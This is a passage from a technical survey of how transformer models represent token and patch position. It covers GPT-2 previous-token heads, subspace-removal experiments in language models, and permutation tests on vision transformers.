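| Running mean | 3.00 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.88 | 5.22 | 5.50 |

Tokens 6 to 10 receive identical inputs but have different outputs after one layer, because each averages over a different number of earlier tokens. The differences persist in longer texts, where the running mean still rises by about half a position per token. Only the tokens in the first group still have identical outputs, because all their values are 3.

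A second intervention tests whether L4H11 depends on information from earlier layers. It leaves the table intact but prevents every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts L4H11's otherwise clean pattern, so the head must depend on something those layers wrote. That information need not come from evenly attending heads, because the intervention also stops L2H2 and L3H3 from attending to the previous token, and L4H11 might rely on those two heads instead.

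### How heads find the previous token

The position information in layer 2 is easiest to measure with a prompt that repeats one word 1,024 times. Subtracting the average activation leaves a component that varies only with position and is almost the same whichever word the prompt repeats. This component forms a helix in nearly the same three directions as the helix in the embedding table, but the two curves are different.

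L2H2 seems to select the previous token by elimination rather than by locating it on this curve. Its raw attention scores, before the causal mask, rise steadily with the position of the attended token. The mask removes all later tokens, so position alone would give the current token the highest score. But the head also gives low scores to tokens that match the current one. This rules out the current token itself and leaves the previous token as the latest one left.

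The toy helix shows why this works better. If the attention matrix turns the query's position vector forward by a quarter-turn, the score becomes

$$S\sin\big(\omega(j-i)\big),$$

which rises as $j$ approaches $i$ and reaches its peak 256 positions later, where the mask hides it. Neighbouring tokens now differ by about $0.0061\,S$, so a gap of 3 requires $S\approx 490$ instead of 160,000. A curve is flat at its peak and steep halfway up, and a head that uses the steep part needs much smaller scores to separate neighbours.

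On a one-turn helix, this works only for recent tokens, because a token more than 512 positions back scores higher than the previous token. A mild preference for tokens further along the axis would correct that, even though the axis doesn't help single out a token by a peak in the score.

Some evidence supports this account of the early heads. Their scores dip at the current token. The account also implies that the previous-token pattern should weaken when a word is doubled, because a head that avoids its own word will also avoid an identical word just before it. The pattern does weaken there, even in L4H11. The early heads are also imprecise, as a shallow slope would predict. In L2H2 and L3H3, the second most attended distance gets on average about a third as much attention as the first, compared with about a hundredth in L4H11.

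L4H11 appears to work differently. Its raw scores have a bright line exactly one token back, which suggests that it combines signals from several rougher heads in earlier layers. Averaging the measured position vectors in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, while the same edit just before L4H11 does little. This edit is more informative than blurring the input table because the early layers cannot restore the detail before L2H2 uses it. GPT-2 does use fine differences in position, but the early layers supply them.

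A further edit shows that L4H11 affects GPT-2's output. On a copying prompt with the string "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 gives "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". This prediction relies on induction heads, which attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token and predict that it will come next. The edit changes L4H11's attention so that "pirate" instead of "turtle" receives the information that "ninja" came before it, and doubles the head's output. GPT-2 then gives "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%.

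GPT-2 switches to the answer expected from the changed order, but the effect nearly disappears without the doubling, perhaps because later layers also read the earlier previous-token heads. The switch shows that GPT-2 uses the relation "comes just after", but not that it uses the number of either position.

A reasonable objection to this account is that it is unclear which heads write the curve that L2H2 reads. Attention plots of all 144 heads show that blurring the input table affects L0H4 and L0H7 but makes little difference to most others, so few heads in the first two layers respond to the table's fine detail. An unchanged attention pattern does not rule a head out, though, because a head that attends evenly can write a running mean whether or not the table is blurred. L1H4 attends fairly evenly, so it is a candidate. Attention plots can't identify the heads responsible. That would require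 editing the heads' outputs.

### Shifting the whole input

Blurring keeps every token near its original place on the curve. Adding the same number to every position moves the whole text along the curve but keeps the words, their order and the distances between them the same. This shift would have no effect on a model that used its embeddings only to get the differences between positions.

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested models of several families and sizes in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022), when many leading language models still used learned embeddings. They gave each sentence consecutive positions starting at a number other than zero, with no text before it. Performance fell noticeably, both on tasks where the models received no examples and on tasks where they trained on a full set. The researchers concluded that models with learned embeddings rely too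 heavily on absolute position.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* explains that training packs several sentences into one long input, so models can see sentences begin almost anywhere. If the models had learned to treat position as relative, they should represent a sentence in roughly the same way wherever it starts.

This is good evidence that the models' behaviour depends on absolute position vectors. It is weaker evidence that they use the position those vectors encode, because the shift also makes the embedding and the causal mask give conflicting information about how far into the text a token is. During training, a token at position 300 could attend to earlier tokens in the same input, but in the shifted test the first token has position 300 and nothing before it.

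In GPT-2 the shift also removes the vector for position 0, which lies far from the rest of the curve. Several early heads attend almost entirely to the first token, and a change in its embedding could disrupt them even if the other positions' embeddings stayed the same. Shifting every token except the first would help separate the two explanations, although it would also increase the distance between the first token and the others.

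### A second position code

Five heads in the early layers of GPT-2 small write position information again, in directions that the embedding table hardly uses. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, identify these heads as L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7.

They found the heads by comparing each head's output with a prediction based only on which words are present. They then studied how the output for a given word varies with the word's position. In these five heads, a smooth function of position accounts for 90–99% of that variation, and a fixed linear function of GPT-2's position embeddings accounts for 61–67% of it.

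Testing whether position can be decoded would not have been enough to identify these heads. A regression on their outputs recovers the token's position with an $R^2$ of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect. But a regression on the outputs of L2H1, a head outside the group, also reaches 0.56, even though at most 4% of that head's variation is a linear function of the embeddings.

Three of the heads, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7, produce the code while attending mostly to the marker that begins every input. The amount of attention they give the marker varies with the position of the attending token. In L1H3, the position embedding predicts that amount with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Because the marker's value vector is the same for every later token, each head in effect adds a fixed vector whose strength depends on position. Small changes in the heads' attention to nearby tokens supply the rest of the code.

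Adler and colleagues are inconsistent about which token's position the heads write. In the main text, they say it is the position of the token the head attends to, but in much of the appendix they treat it as the position of the token the head writes to. The second reading fits the three heads that attend to the opening marker, because copying the marker's position would always give the same value. For L1H2, which usually attends one token back, the two positions are nearly equal.

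The new code mostly uses different directions from the old one instead of simply amplifying it. For positions 8 to 191, the range that Adler and colleagues studied, ten directions hold 99.8% of the variation in the original embeddings. The five heads place between 0.2% and 18.8% of their positional variation in those directions, yet the vectors they write are about as long as the original ones or longer. This seems to conflict with the finding that the layer-2 helix lies in nearly the same three directions as the embedding table. The most likely reason is that the layer-2 measurement covered all 1,024 positions, over which the original embeddings vary far more, and used repeated words instead of ordinary text.

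Adler and colleagues tested whether later layers use the new code. They found 20 directions that account for 88% of the variation in the five heads' combined positional output, then removed those directions from the outputs of these heads only, leaving the original embeddings in the residual stream.

| What the experimenters removed | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|
| The 20 directions, from the five heads' outputs | 0.0117 nats |
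| A random set of 20 directions | 0.0011 nats |
| The same 20 directions, from other heads in layer 1 | 0.0003 nats |

Prediction error is measured in nats here, and a rise of 0.0117 nats increases perplexity by about 1.2%. The paper's figure of an effect 38 times as large as the controls applies only to the comparison with other heads. The effect is about 11 times as large as that of random directions.

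Both controls are fairly weak, because the other heads write little into these directions and random directions capture little of any head's output. But Adler and colleagues chose the directions based on how the outputs vary with position rather than searching for the largest effect, which makes the kind of misleading result Makelov and colleagues describe less likely.

The types of tokens affected also suggest that the removed code carries position. Loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats, and by 0.016 for tokens that begin a word. It hardly changed for punctuation and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. The removal altered attention patterns mainly in layer 2, right after most of the new code enters the residual stream, so heads there probably read it. Adler and colleagues suggest that the heads give later layers a position signal with less word content mixed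 in than the original embeddings have, but they label this as interpretation.

The experiment shows that the original embeddings cannot fully replace what the five heads write. But as with other removals, some of the loss may come from taking away a signal the model normally receives, rather than from the missing position information. Giving a token at position 50 the code that these heads write at position 150 would help separate these two causes.

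## Removing position subspaces from language models

Adler and colleagues knew which five heads wrote the code they removed. Researchers often don't know where a model writes position, so they estimate which directions of the residual stream vary with position and remove those from every token's activation. Let the columns of $U$ be $r$ such directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The edited activation is

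$$h' = h - UU^\top h.$$

The product $U^\top h$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along the $r$ directions, and multiplying by $U$ turns them back into a vector. Subtracting this vector from $h$ leaves an activation that is zero along those directions and otherwise unchanged. A milder version subtracts $UU^\top(h-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average activation, so every token has the average value along those directions. Both versions also remove any word content that lies in the same directions.

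Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of experiment in *Amnesic Probing*, where they applied it to grammatical properties in BERT. They trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until a new probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then compared how well BERT predicted words after this removal with how well it did after removing the same number of random directions. The table gives some of their results for BERT's last layer. The intact model predicts about 94% of words correctly because its input in this test includes the word it has to predict.

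| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence a model uses a property if removing random directions does as much harm as removing the property's own. They found no such evidence for phrase starts, even though a probe finds them easily. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the harm done by removal, although six is a small number for a correlation.

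The null result for phrase starts applies only to that layer and task. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, removing phrase starts from the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for removing random directions. Removing phrase starts from layer 5 or 7 lowered accuracy more. BERT could also rebuild some of the information an edit removed. In the test with visible words, removing part of speech from any one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of new probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

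### Estimating the directions

Repeated probing works badly for removing exact position. Each round can remove as many directions as there are labels, and GPT-2 has 1,024 positions but only 768 dimensions, so a single round could delete the whole activation. Removing the grammatical relations in the table comes close to this, deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many random dimensions also leaves BERT almost unable to predict words, so we can learn little from comparing the two.

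A regression on the position number removes only one direction per round, but it can miss part of a curve. On a helix that makes one full turn over the input, one of the two circular coordinates follows a cosine, so its values in the second half mirror those in the first. That coordinate has no linear correlation with position, and the regression would leave it in place.

Averaging the activations at each position, as Song and Zhong do, avoids both problems. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) replaces ordinary texts with 32 sequences, each made of an opening marker and 127 random tokens. Averaging mostly cancels content that is unrelated across sequences, leaving about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 18%, of its usual spread. Content at the first position does not cancel, because the marker is the same token in every sequence. If the marker's activation is unusually large, the main direction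 of variation among the averages may only separate the marker from the other positions.

The top principal components of the averages are the directions along which the averages vary most. The model may not use these directions, even though they are the obvious ones to remove. Suppose the position parts at four successive positions are $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The first coordinate shows which half of the input a token is in and accounts for 99% of the variance, while the second differs between neighbours. Removing the top component, which is the first coordinate, would not affect a head that distinguishes neighbours by the second.

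### Choosing directions that attention uses

Wang's alternative is to start from the directions that attention heads use most. Besides its query, key and value matrices, each head has an output matrix, which writes to the residual stream. For one of these matrices $X$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the score is

$$C^2(X,v)=\frac{\|X^\top v\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2},$$

where $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $X$. The score is the share of the matrix's squared weight that lies along $v$. Wang adds up the scores over every head and over the model's embedding and output matrices, and finds the ten orthogonal directions with the highest totals.

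Finally, Wang picks two of the ten directions. Replacing $X$ with the position embedding table gives a direction's position score, and replacing it with the token embeddings gives its content score. Wang keeps the two directions with the highest ratio of position score to content score. Pythia models use rotary embeddings and have no position embedding table, so Wang uses the averages from the middle layer, minus their overall mean, instead. The choice of directions for Pythia therefore depends on activations as well as weights.

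Wang tests induction, or copying a repeated sequence. Each prompt has an opening marker and 128 random tokens, followed by the same 128 tokens. The copying gain is the average prediction loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, these losses are 12.56 and 0.25 nats, so the gain is 12.31 nats. Wang removes the two directions at the input to every layer and again before the output matrix, so that no layer can read a signal in those directions even if an earlier layer rebuilds it.

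The table gives the percentage of the copying gain that each removal destroys, with the rise in loss on ordinary text in brackets. The positional components are the top two principal components of the position table or, for Pythia, of the averages.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Top two positional components | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6 nats) | 31.3% (+0.4) | 0.2% (+0.1) |
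| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 2.3% (+0.1) | 1.3% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 2.0% (+0.0) | 0.1% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% (+8.1) | 32.1% (+4.2) | 3.0% (+0.2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 87.9% (+6.5) | 0.2% (+0.0) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 68.1% (+9.3) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

The GPT-2 results show that the directions with the most positional variance need not be the ones a behaviour depends on. In GPT-2 large, removing the top two positional components hardly affects copying or ordinary text, so testing only those components could wrongly suggest that copying doesn't use position. Pythia-2.8B is an exception. Removing its positional components damages copying slightly more than removing Wang's pair does, and affects ordinary text less.

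Heavy use by attention is also not enough to identify the directions. In Pythia-160m, Wang removed the two directions with the highest total scores, ignoring position, and this destroyed only 46% of the copying gain, compared with 95.8% for the pair chosen by the position ratio. However, Pythia-160m is the poorest copier of the six models. Even before any removal, its loss on the repeated block is 9.79 nats, while assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Much of its gain comes from making less confident wrong predictions the second time.

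### How specific is the damage?

Removing the two directions also makes the Pythia models much worse at predicting ordinary text. A loss increase of 8.1 nats multiplies perplexity by about 3,300, and the increase is even greater in the larger Pythia models. A model that can barely predict text may stop copying for many reasons, so these removals are weak evidence of a special link between the two directions and copying.

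The evidence from GPT-2 small is better. Removing the top two principal components of its activations on ordinary text destroys 87.4% of the copying gain but raises the loss by 7.0 nats. Removing Wang's pair destroys more of the gain and raises the loss by only 1.6 nats, though that increase is still too large to come from lost copying alone. In a separate experiment, Wang held 30 related heads at their average output, which destroyed 94.7% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats.

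Some of the extra damage may come from setting the components of $h$ along the removed directions to zero. Wang keeps the average output when switching off heads, but the experiment on directions uses $h-UU^\top h$, which also removes the average along those directions. Repeating that experiment with $h-UU^\top(h-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average of $h$, would show how much of the damage comes from losing the average.

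The experiment is uninformative for a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because removing even two random directions destroys 60–98% of its copying gain. Wang therefore leaves it out of the comparison. A single dimension accounts for 43% of the variance in this model's activations, which may make it unusually fragile.

None of these removals tests whether the position encoded in Wang's two directions matters. A closer test would be to swap the values along those directions between two neighbouring tokens in the first block. If the model uses the directions to keep track of order, it should then copy those tokens in the wrong order.

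### Distance between brackets

Removing a position subspace can also do little harm because the removal comes too late in the network. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets, such as `([{}])`. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models have two layers with one attention head each, and the main model has 64-dimensional activations.

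Distance here means the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs, not the number of tokens. In the example, the outer brackets are five tokens apart but two steps apart in the tree. Sharma and colleagues trained a linear map so that the distance between two mapped activations would match this tree distance. The match was weak, with a correlation of 0.35 on ordinary test strings.

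They then removed the map's main directions and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten tokens after their partners.

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Loss of accuracy: distance directions | Loss of accuracy: random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

By the rule from amnesic probing, this is no evidence of use. Removing random directions does so much harm partly because the model is small. Eight random directions contain an eighth of an activation's squared length on average, compared with about 1% in GPT-2 small, and the model must also distinguish 42 tokens in the same 64 dimensions. Most of the information the model needs for its answer evidently lies outside the distance directions.

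However, a second experiment suggests that attention uses these directions. Sharma and colleagues passed them through the second layer's query and key matrices and removed the resulting directions from the queries and keys. With eight directions removed, attention from closing brackets to the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78, from nearly 1. They conclude that attention probably uses the distance information, though they also describe this information as not behaviourally necessary in the residual stream.

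The two results are compatible if the first test removed the directions too late in the model to matter. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the last layer and appear to have removed the directions there too, since they describe the random directions as coming from the same layer. By then the second layer's attention has already found the opening bracket. Only the output matrix is applied to the activation after that, and this step depends on the type of bracket, not the distance. In another test, they changed an opening bracket so that the model gave the wrong answer, then restored activations from the original run at different stages. Restoring the closing bracket's activation before the second layer's attention recovered nothing, while restoring it just after recovered the right answer every time.

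The query and key experiment is not conclusive either, because it can remove more than distance. Suppose the query matrix turns an activation $(a,b)$ into the query $(a+b,\,b)$, and the distance direction is $(1,0)$. The activation $(0,1)$ contains no distance information, and its query is $(1,1)$. The matrix maps the distance direction to $(1,0)$, so removing that direction from the query still changes it to $(0,1)$. Sharma and colleagues also don't report a comparison with removing random directions from the queries and keys. This matters because removing eight random directions from the model's residual stream reduces its accuracy by almost half.

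The near-zero effect at the last layer therefore isn't good evidence that the model doesn't use distance. A better test would fit the directions to the input of the second layer, remove them only from the copy that attention reads, and compare the result with that of removing random directions at the same point.

### Finding a position subspace without labels

All these methods need position labels or a guess about what to look for. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, found a position subspace in GPT-2 small using neither. They rotate the activations, split the rotated coordinates into blocks, and train the rotation so that each activation has a close neighbour within every block. If a block encodes only position, any two tokens at position 118 are close neighbours in it, whatever the words are. If a block also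 encodes the current word, close neighbours must match in both position and word, which is much rarer. When two blocks share too much information, the procedure merges them.

After layer 4 (counting from zero), this procedure gave 11 blocks. To interpret them, Huang and Hahn took one token's activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those most similar to it within a block. In one 32-dimensional block, the matches had different words and topics but nearly the same token index. Other blocks held the current word, the previous word and the topic of the text. A 32-dimensional position block also appeared after layer 9. The procedure allowed no blocks smaller than 32 dimensions, so position may need fewer. That would fit the 8 to 13 dimensions that Song and Zhong found.

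Huang and Hahn then swapped single blocks between two runs of the sentences about John, Mary and the store. In one test, they reversed the names in the opening clause, so "Mary and John" became "John and Mary". They swapped blocks after layer 4 at the tokens right after the two names, where GPT-2 stores which word came before. Swapping the block that encodes the previous word lowered the score difference between the right and wrong names by 3.60, compared with 0.03 for the next most effective block. In five such tests, the effects were usually concentrated in one or a few blocks. On a scale from 0 for evenly spread to nearly 1 for a single block, concentration averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation. Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using these same tests, which inflates the result a little, but even the worst setting scored 0.52.

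These swaps show that GPT-2 uses the previous-word block, but they don't test whether it uses the position block. Reversing two one-token names leaves every edited token at the same index, so the position block should have nearly the same value in both runs. Swapping it would do almost nothing, whether or not later layers use it. A test of the position block needs a donor from a different index, for example from the same sentence with extra text in front.

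Huang and Hahn argue that combining blocks from different runs should rarely create an activation unlike those the model normally produces, because their method makes the blocks as independent as possible. That would also make the misleading swaps that Makelov and colleagues describe less likely.

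## Permuting embeddings and shuffling patches

Researchers have to estimate a position subspace from activations, and the estimate can be wrong. In a vision transformer with added position embeddings, they can avoid this problem by editing position or content directly, because the two are still separate just before the first layer. Shuffling the patches while leaving the embeddings fixed gives the same image label as permuting the embeddings while leaving the patches fixed.

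### Why the two edits are equivalent

Let the rows of $X$ be the patch vectors, the rows of $E$ their position embeddings, and $P$ a permutation matrix. Write $f(Z)$ for the class token's final state when the patch rows entering the first layer are $Z$. The class token and its own embedding stay where they are. The whole encoder is permutation equivariant, as *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) proves, and the class token is not one of the reordered rows. So $f(PZ)=f(Z)$, and therefore

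$$f(PX+E)=f\big(P(X+P^{-1}E)\big)=f(X+P^{-1}E).$$

The left side is the output for shuffled patches with fixed embeddings, and the right side is the output for fixed patches with the embeddings permuted by the inverse permutation.

Take three patches A, B and C with embeddings $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Shuffling the patches into the order B, C, A gives $B+p_1$, $C+p_2$ and $A+p_3$. Keeping the patches in place and reordering the embeddings to $p_3$, $p_1$, $p_2$ gives the same three vectors in a different order, $A+p_3$, $B+p_1$ and $C+p_2$.

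If $P$ is uniformly random, so is its inverse, and a model's average accuracy is the same under both edits. The models that lost most of their accuracy when Mannes and colleagues permuted the embeddings would therefore do about as badly on images with shuffled patches.

The proof requires every patch to keep its exact content. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, cut images into grids of various sizes and shuffled the pieces. With a 14 by 14 grid, the pieces of a 224-pixel image are the model's own patches, so the equivalence holds. With an 8 by 8 grid, the pieces would be 28 pixels wide, and most of the resulting 16-pixel patches would combine parts of several original patches, which no permutation of the embeddings can reproduce. Naseer and colleagues found that accuracy peaks when the shuffling grid matches the patch grid.

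Some vision transformers have a convolutional stem, a few layers of overlapping filters that process the image before it becomes tokens. In these models, shuffling the image patches changes the content of tokens near every new border, although shuffling the stem's output is still equivalent to permuting the embeddings. The equivalence also fails if attention depends on a token's place in the sequence, as it does with a causal mask or Swin's local attention windows. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) points out that Transformer-XL, Longformer and Mamba are also sensitive to patch order because of how they avoid the heavy computation of full attention on long sequences.

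### Missing, wrong and inconsistent positions

Experimenters use three edits to the embeddings that are easy to confuse:

- Zeroing the embeddings gives the model no position.
- Applying one permutation to every image gives it wrong but consistent positions, so a patch in the top left corner always has the same wrong embedding.
- Drawing a fresh permutation for each image makes the positions both wrong and inconsistent.

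If a trained classifier labels each image independently, applying the same permutation to every image is nearly the same test as drawing a new one for each image. The two accuracies differ only because some permutations reduce accuracy more than others.

The difference between using one shared permutation and a fresh one for each image matters when learning from many images or comparing them. A probe trained on activations with a shared permutation can still decode every position, as the earlier results showed. With fresh permutations, a probe for a patch's place in the image would have to rely on the patches' content alone.

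Shuffling every training image with the same permutation should not affect how well a model learns if its position embeddings are learned and start out random. The shuffle is equivalent to relabeling the rows of the embedding table, so training is otherwise unchanged. If the permutation changes at every step, however, no embedding can come to represent a particular place in the image.

### Which models keep a grid when the patches move?

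Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, a single-author paper separate from the work with colleagues, tested this by training small models from scratch. The paper defines the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC), which measures whether patches close together on the image grid have similar activations. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the activations of patches $i$ and $j$, averaged over images, and let $D_{ij}$ be the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Then

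$$\mathrm{SSDC}=\rho\big(\{S_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values.

Untrained models without position encodings score between 0.57 and 0.64 on SSDC when images are unshuffled, so a high SSDC alone does not show that a model has learned anything about position. Mannes attributes these scores to the architecture and to the structure of natural images, where neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

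Random permutation at inference removes this contribution from content by shuffling the patches of a test image while leaving each embedding or rotation at its original place in the sequence. SSDC then compares the activations by their place in the sequence, not by where the patches came from. Grid structure that comes only from the patches' content disappears, but some of the structure that comes from the position encoding can survive.

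This result is consistent with the earlier finding that SSDC fell to about zero when Mannes and colleagues permuted trained models' embeddings. The two edits produce the same activations in a different order. The earlier measurement compared activations by the patches' places in the image, which no longer matched the embeddings. The measurement under random permutation at inference compares them by the embeddings' own places, so it can detect a grid that the earlier one misses.

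The models in Mannes's experiment have about 22 million parameters and learned to classify images from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. One group had learned embeddings but received a new random patch order at every training step. The table gives averages over four training runs. Its last column shows how much of its accuracy each model loses when the test images are heavily compressed.

| Position during training | Accuracy | Grid structure when patches move | Share of accuracy lost to JPEG compression |
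|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embeddings | 64.1% | survives | 43.5% |
| Sinusoidal embeddings | 65.7% | survives | 43.5% |
| Rotary encoding | 69.0% | survives | 29.9% |
| None | 56.8% | near zero in every layer | 64.6% |
| Learned embeddings, patches constantly reshuffled | 56.0% | near zero in every layer | 63.0% |

When patches are shuffled, grid structure persists only in models trained with a stable link between a patch's index and its place in the image. On unshuffled images, SSDC rises with depth even in models without position encodings and in those trained on constantly reshuffled patches, so it can't be used to distinguish the groups. The models trained on reshuffled patches had position embeddings throughout training but classified images no better than models that never had any.

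Some of these results follow from the mathematics. Without position encodings, shuffling only reorders the activations, so SSDC must fall to about zero. In the models trained with constant reshuffling, every embedding appears equally often with every part of the image, so training does not push the embeddings toward a grid arrangement.

The result for sinusoidal embeddings is also unsurprising, because neighbouring positions have similar vectors before training begins. Mannes reports an untrained baseline only for models without encodings. An untrained model with sinusoidal embeddings would show how much of the surviving structure comes from the sinusoidal formula. The learned embeddings are better evidence that training builds the grid, since they aren't computed from a formula.

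The surviving structure appears within the first few layers in models with added position embeddings, but builds up gradually with depth in rotary models. This is expected, since rotary models introduce position through attention at every layer.

SSDC describes activations, not behaviour, so Mannes also looked for a link between the two. Multiplying the learned embeddings by 0.4 at test time removed the 0.47 rise in SSDC across the first layer under shuffling. It also increased the share of accuracy lost to JPEG compression from 43% to 63%, close to the loss in models trained without encodings.

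This fits the idea that a stable positional reference helps when compression damages the patches' content. But scaling down all the embeddings preserves their arrangement while weakening them relative to content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of losing grid structure and weakening the signal. Mannes acknowledges this. The results also cover only one model size and one fairly small dataset.

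### Identical pixels at different positions

Consistent positions matter directly when comparing two images. Shi and colleagues took two overlapping crops of the same photograph, one shifted sideways by one, two or three steps. A patch in the overlap has identical pixels in both crops but a different position. In DINOv2, a self-supervised model with added position embeddings, the average cosine similarity between a patch's two activations was 0.68 at an offset of one and 0.53 at an offset of three.

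Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of similarity to mismatched positions, but each crop also contains a strip that the other lacks, and attention mixes information from that strip into the overlap. They tested their explanation by giving matching patches the same position index. At an offset of three, this raised the similarity from 0.67 to 0.87 in CLIP but only from 0.53 to 0.58 in DINOv2. In SigLIP2 it lowered the similarity from 0.69 to 0.62, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across models. Mismatched positions therefore seem to explain much of the loss in some models and little in others.

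High similarity isn't always informative either. BEiT's similarity is above 0.999 at every offset, but its activations for neighbouring patches with different content are about as similar.

### Matching two views of a scene

Shi and colleagues then used 370 stereo pairs, each with a left and a right view of the same scene. An object's disparity is the difference between its horizontal positions in the two views. They compared the activation at each point in the left view with the activations along the same row of the right view. They turned the similarities into weights with a softmax and took the weighted average displacement as the estimated disparity.

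They repeated the test with the position encodings zeroed, with one random permutation shared by both views, and with a fresh permutation for each view. The table gives the average error in pixels on images 448 pixels wide.

| Model | Position encoding | Intact | Zeroed | Same shuffle in both views | Different shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | added | 11.40 | 24.21 | 8.35 | 63.86 |
| DINOv2 | added | 12.64 | 38.08 | 9.93 | 65.29 |
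| CLIP | added | 21.39 | 53.80 | 19.24 | 66.75 |
| Data2Vec | relative bias | 17.55 | 39.64 | 29.02 | 62.87 |
| DINOv3 | rotary | 11.66 | 51.89 | 60.36 | 60.51 |
| MLCD | rotary | 23.25 | 38.36 | 59.36 | 59.39 |

For DINOv2, scrambling the layout doesn't hurt matching if both views are scrambled the same way. If they are scrambled differently, the error is much larger than with no positions. Matching therefore requires the two views to share a layout, but that layout doesn't have to be the image's true one.

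This is partly because most disparities in the chosen images are smaller than one patch, so matching points usually lie in patches with the same index. Even a method that ignored the pictures and always matched equal indices would be off by less than a patch for most points. With a shared permutation, patches with the same index still receive the same embedding, which can be used to match them. With separate permutations, patches with the same embedding usually don't contain matching points.

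The same reasoning may explain why the shared shuffle lowers the error in all seven models with added embeddings that Shi and colleagues report. In the true layout, neighbouring patches have similar embeddings, so the weighted average includes several patches close to the correct match. Shuffling gives neighbours unrelated embeddings and makes the exact match stand out. At larger disparities, a common label would hinder matching because the same object would have different labels in the two views, as it does in the crops.

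The rotary models do badly even when both views share a shuffle. A rotary model adds no position vector to a patch, so matching patches have no common label. If $\pi$ is the permutation, shuffling the rotations changes the offset between patches $i$ and $j$ from $j-i$ to $\pi(j)-\pi(i)$. A head that normally gathers information from nearby patches then gathers it from patches scattered across the image.

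The missing label can't be the whole explanation. If two nearly identical views go through the same scrambled attention, their activations should still be similar at matching places. Data2Vec also adds no position vector, yet its error is 29.02 with a shared shuffle and 62.87 with separate ones. In the rotary models, scrambled attention may make the patches so hard to tell apart that small differences between the views determine which patches match. Or the code may not have applied the same rotations to both views. Using one image as both views would be a simple way to check this, because shared rotations would then produce identical activations.

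A network can also learn to handle mismatched positions. VGGT reconstructs scenes from several views, and it starts from DINOv2 activations whose position embeddings are unchanged. When Shi and colleagues gave it overlapping crops, the similarity between matching patches fell in the early layers and then rose to nearly 1 by the last. A probe could still read each patch's index almost perfectly from the 13th layer on. VGGT evidently brings the two views together without discarding their original positions, and Shi and colleagues suggest it may do this by computing a common coordinate system.

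### The claim that vision transformers ignore patch order

Early experiments gave vision transformers a reputation for being insensitive to patch order. Naseer and colleagues found that shuffling image pieces harmed DeiT models less than it harmed convolutional networks, and concluded that transformers show "high permutation invariance". They also argued that position encodings have only a limited effect on how these models represent an image's structure.

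How robust a vision transformer seems depends on the comparison. It can lose much less accuracy than a convolutional network and still lose most of it. With permuted embeddings, the supervised model that Mannes and colleagues tested lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy, though it still scored far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand categories.

The supposed insensitivity prompted several new training methods. Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues (2022), in *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy*, took it as a sign that much of a transformer's power comes from recognising which patches occur together. They trained a model without position embeddings to predict where each patch belonged. When the model could see every patch, it solved the task almost perfectly.

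This pretraining also reduced the benefit of embeddings in later training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a model trained only on labels scored 73.4% with embeddings and 64.6% without them. After pretraining, the scores were 84.0% and 82.6%. A model can therefore get much of the information that embeddings provide from patch content, at least if it has been trained to put patches in order.

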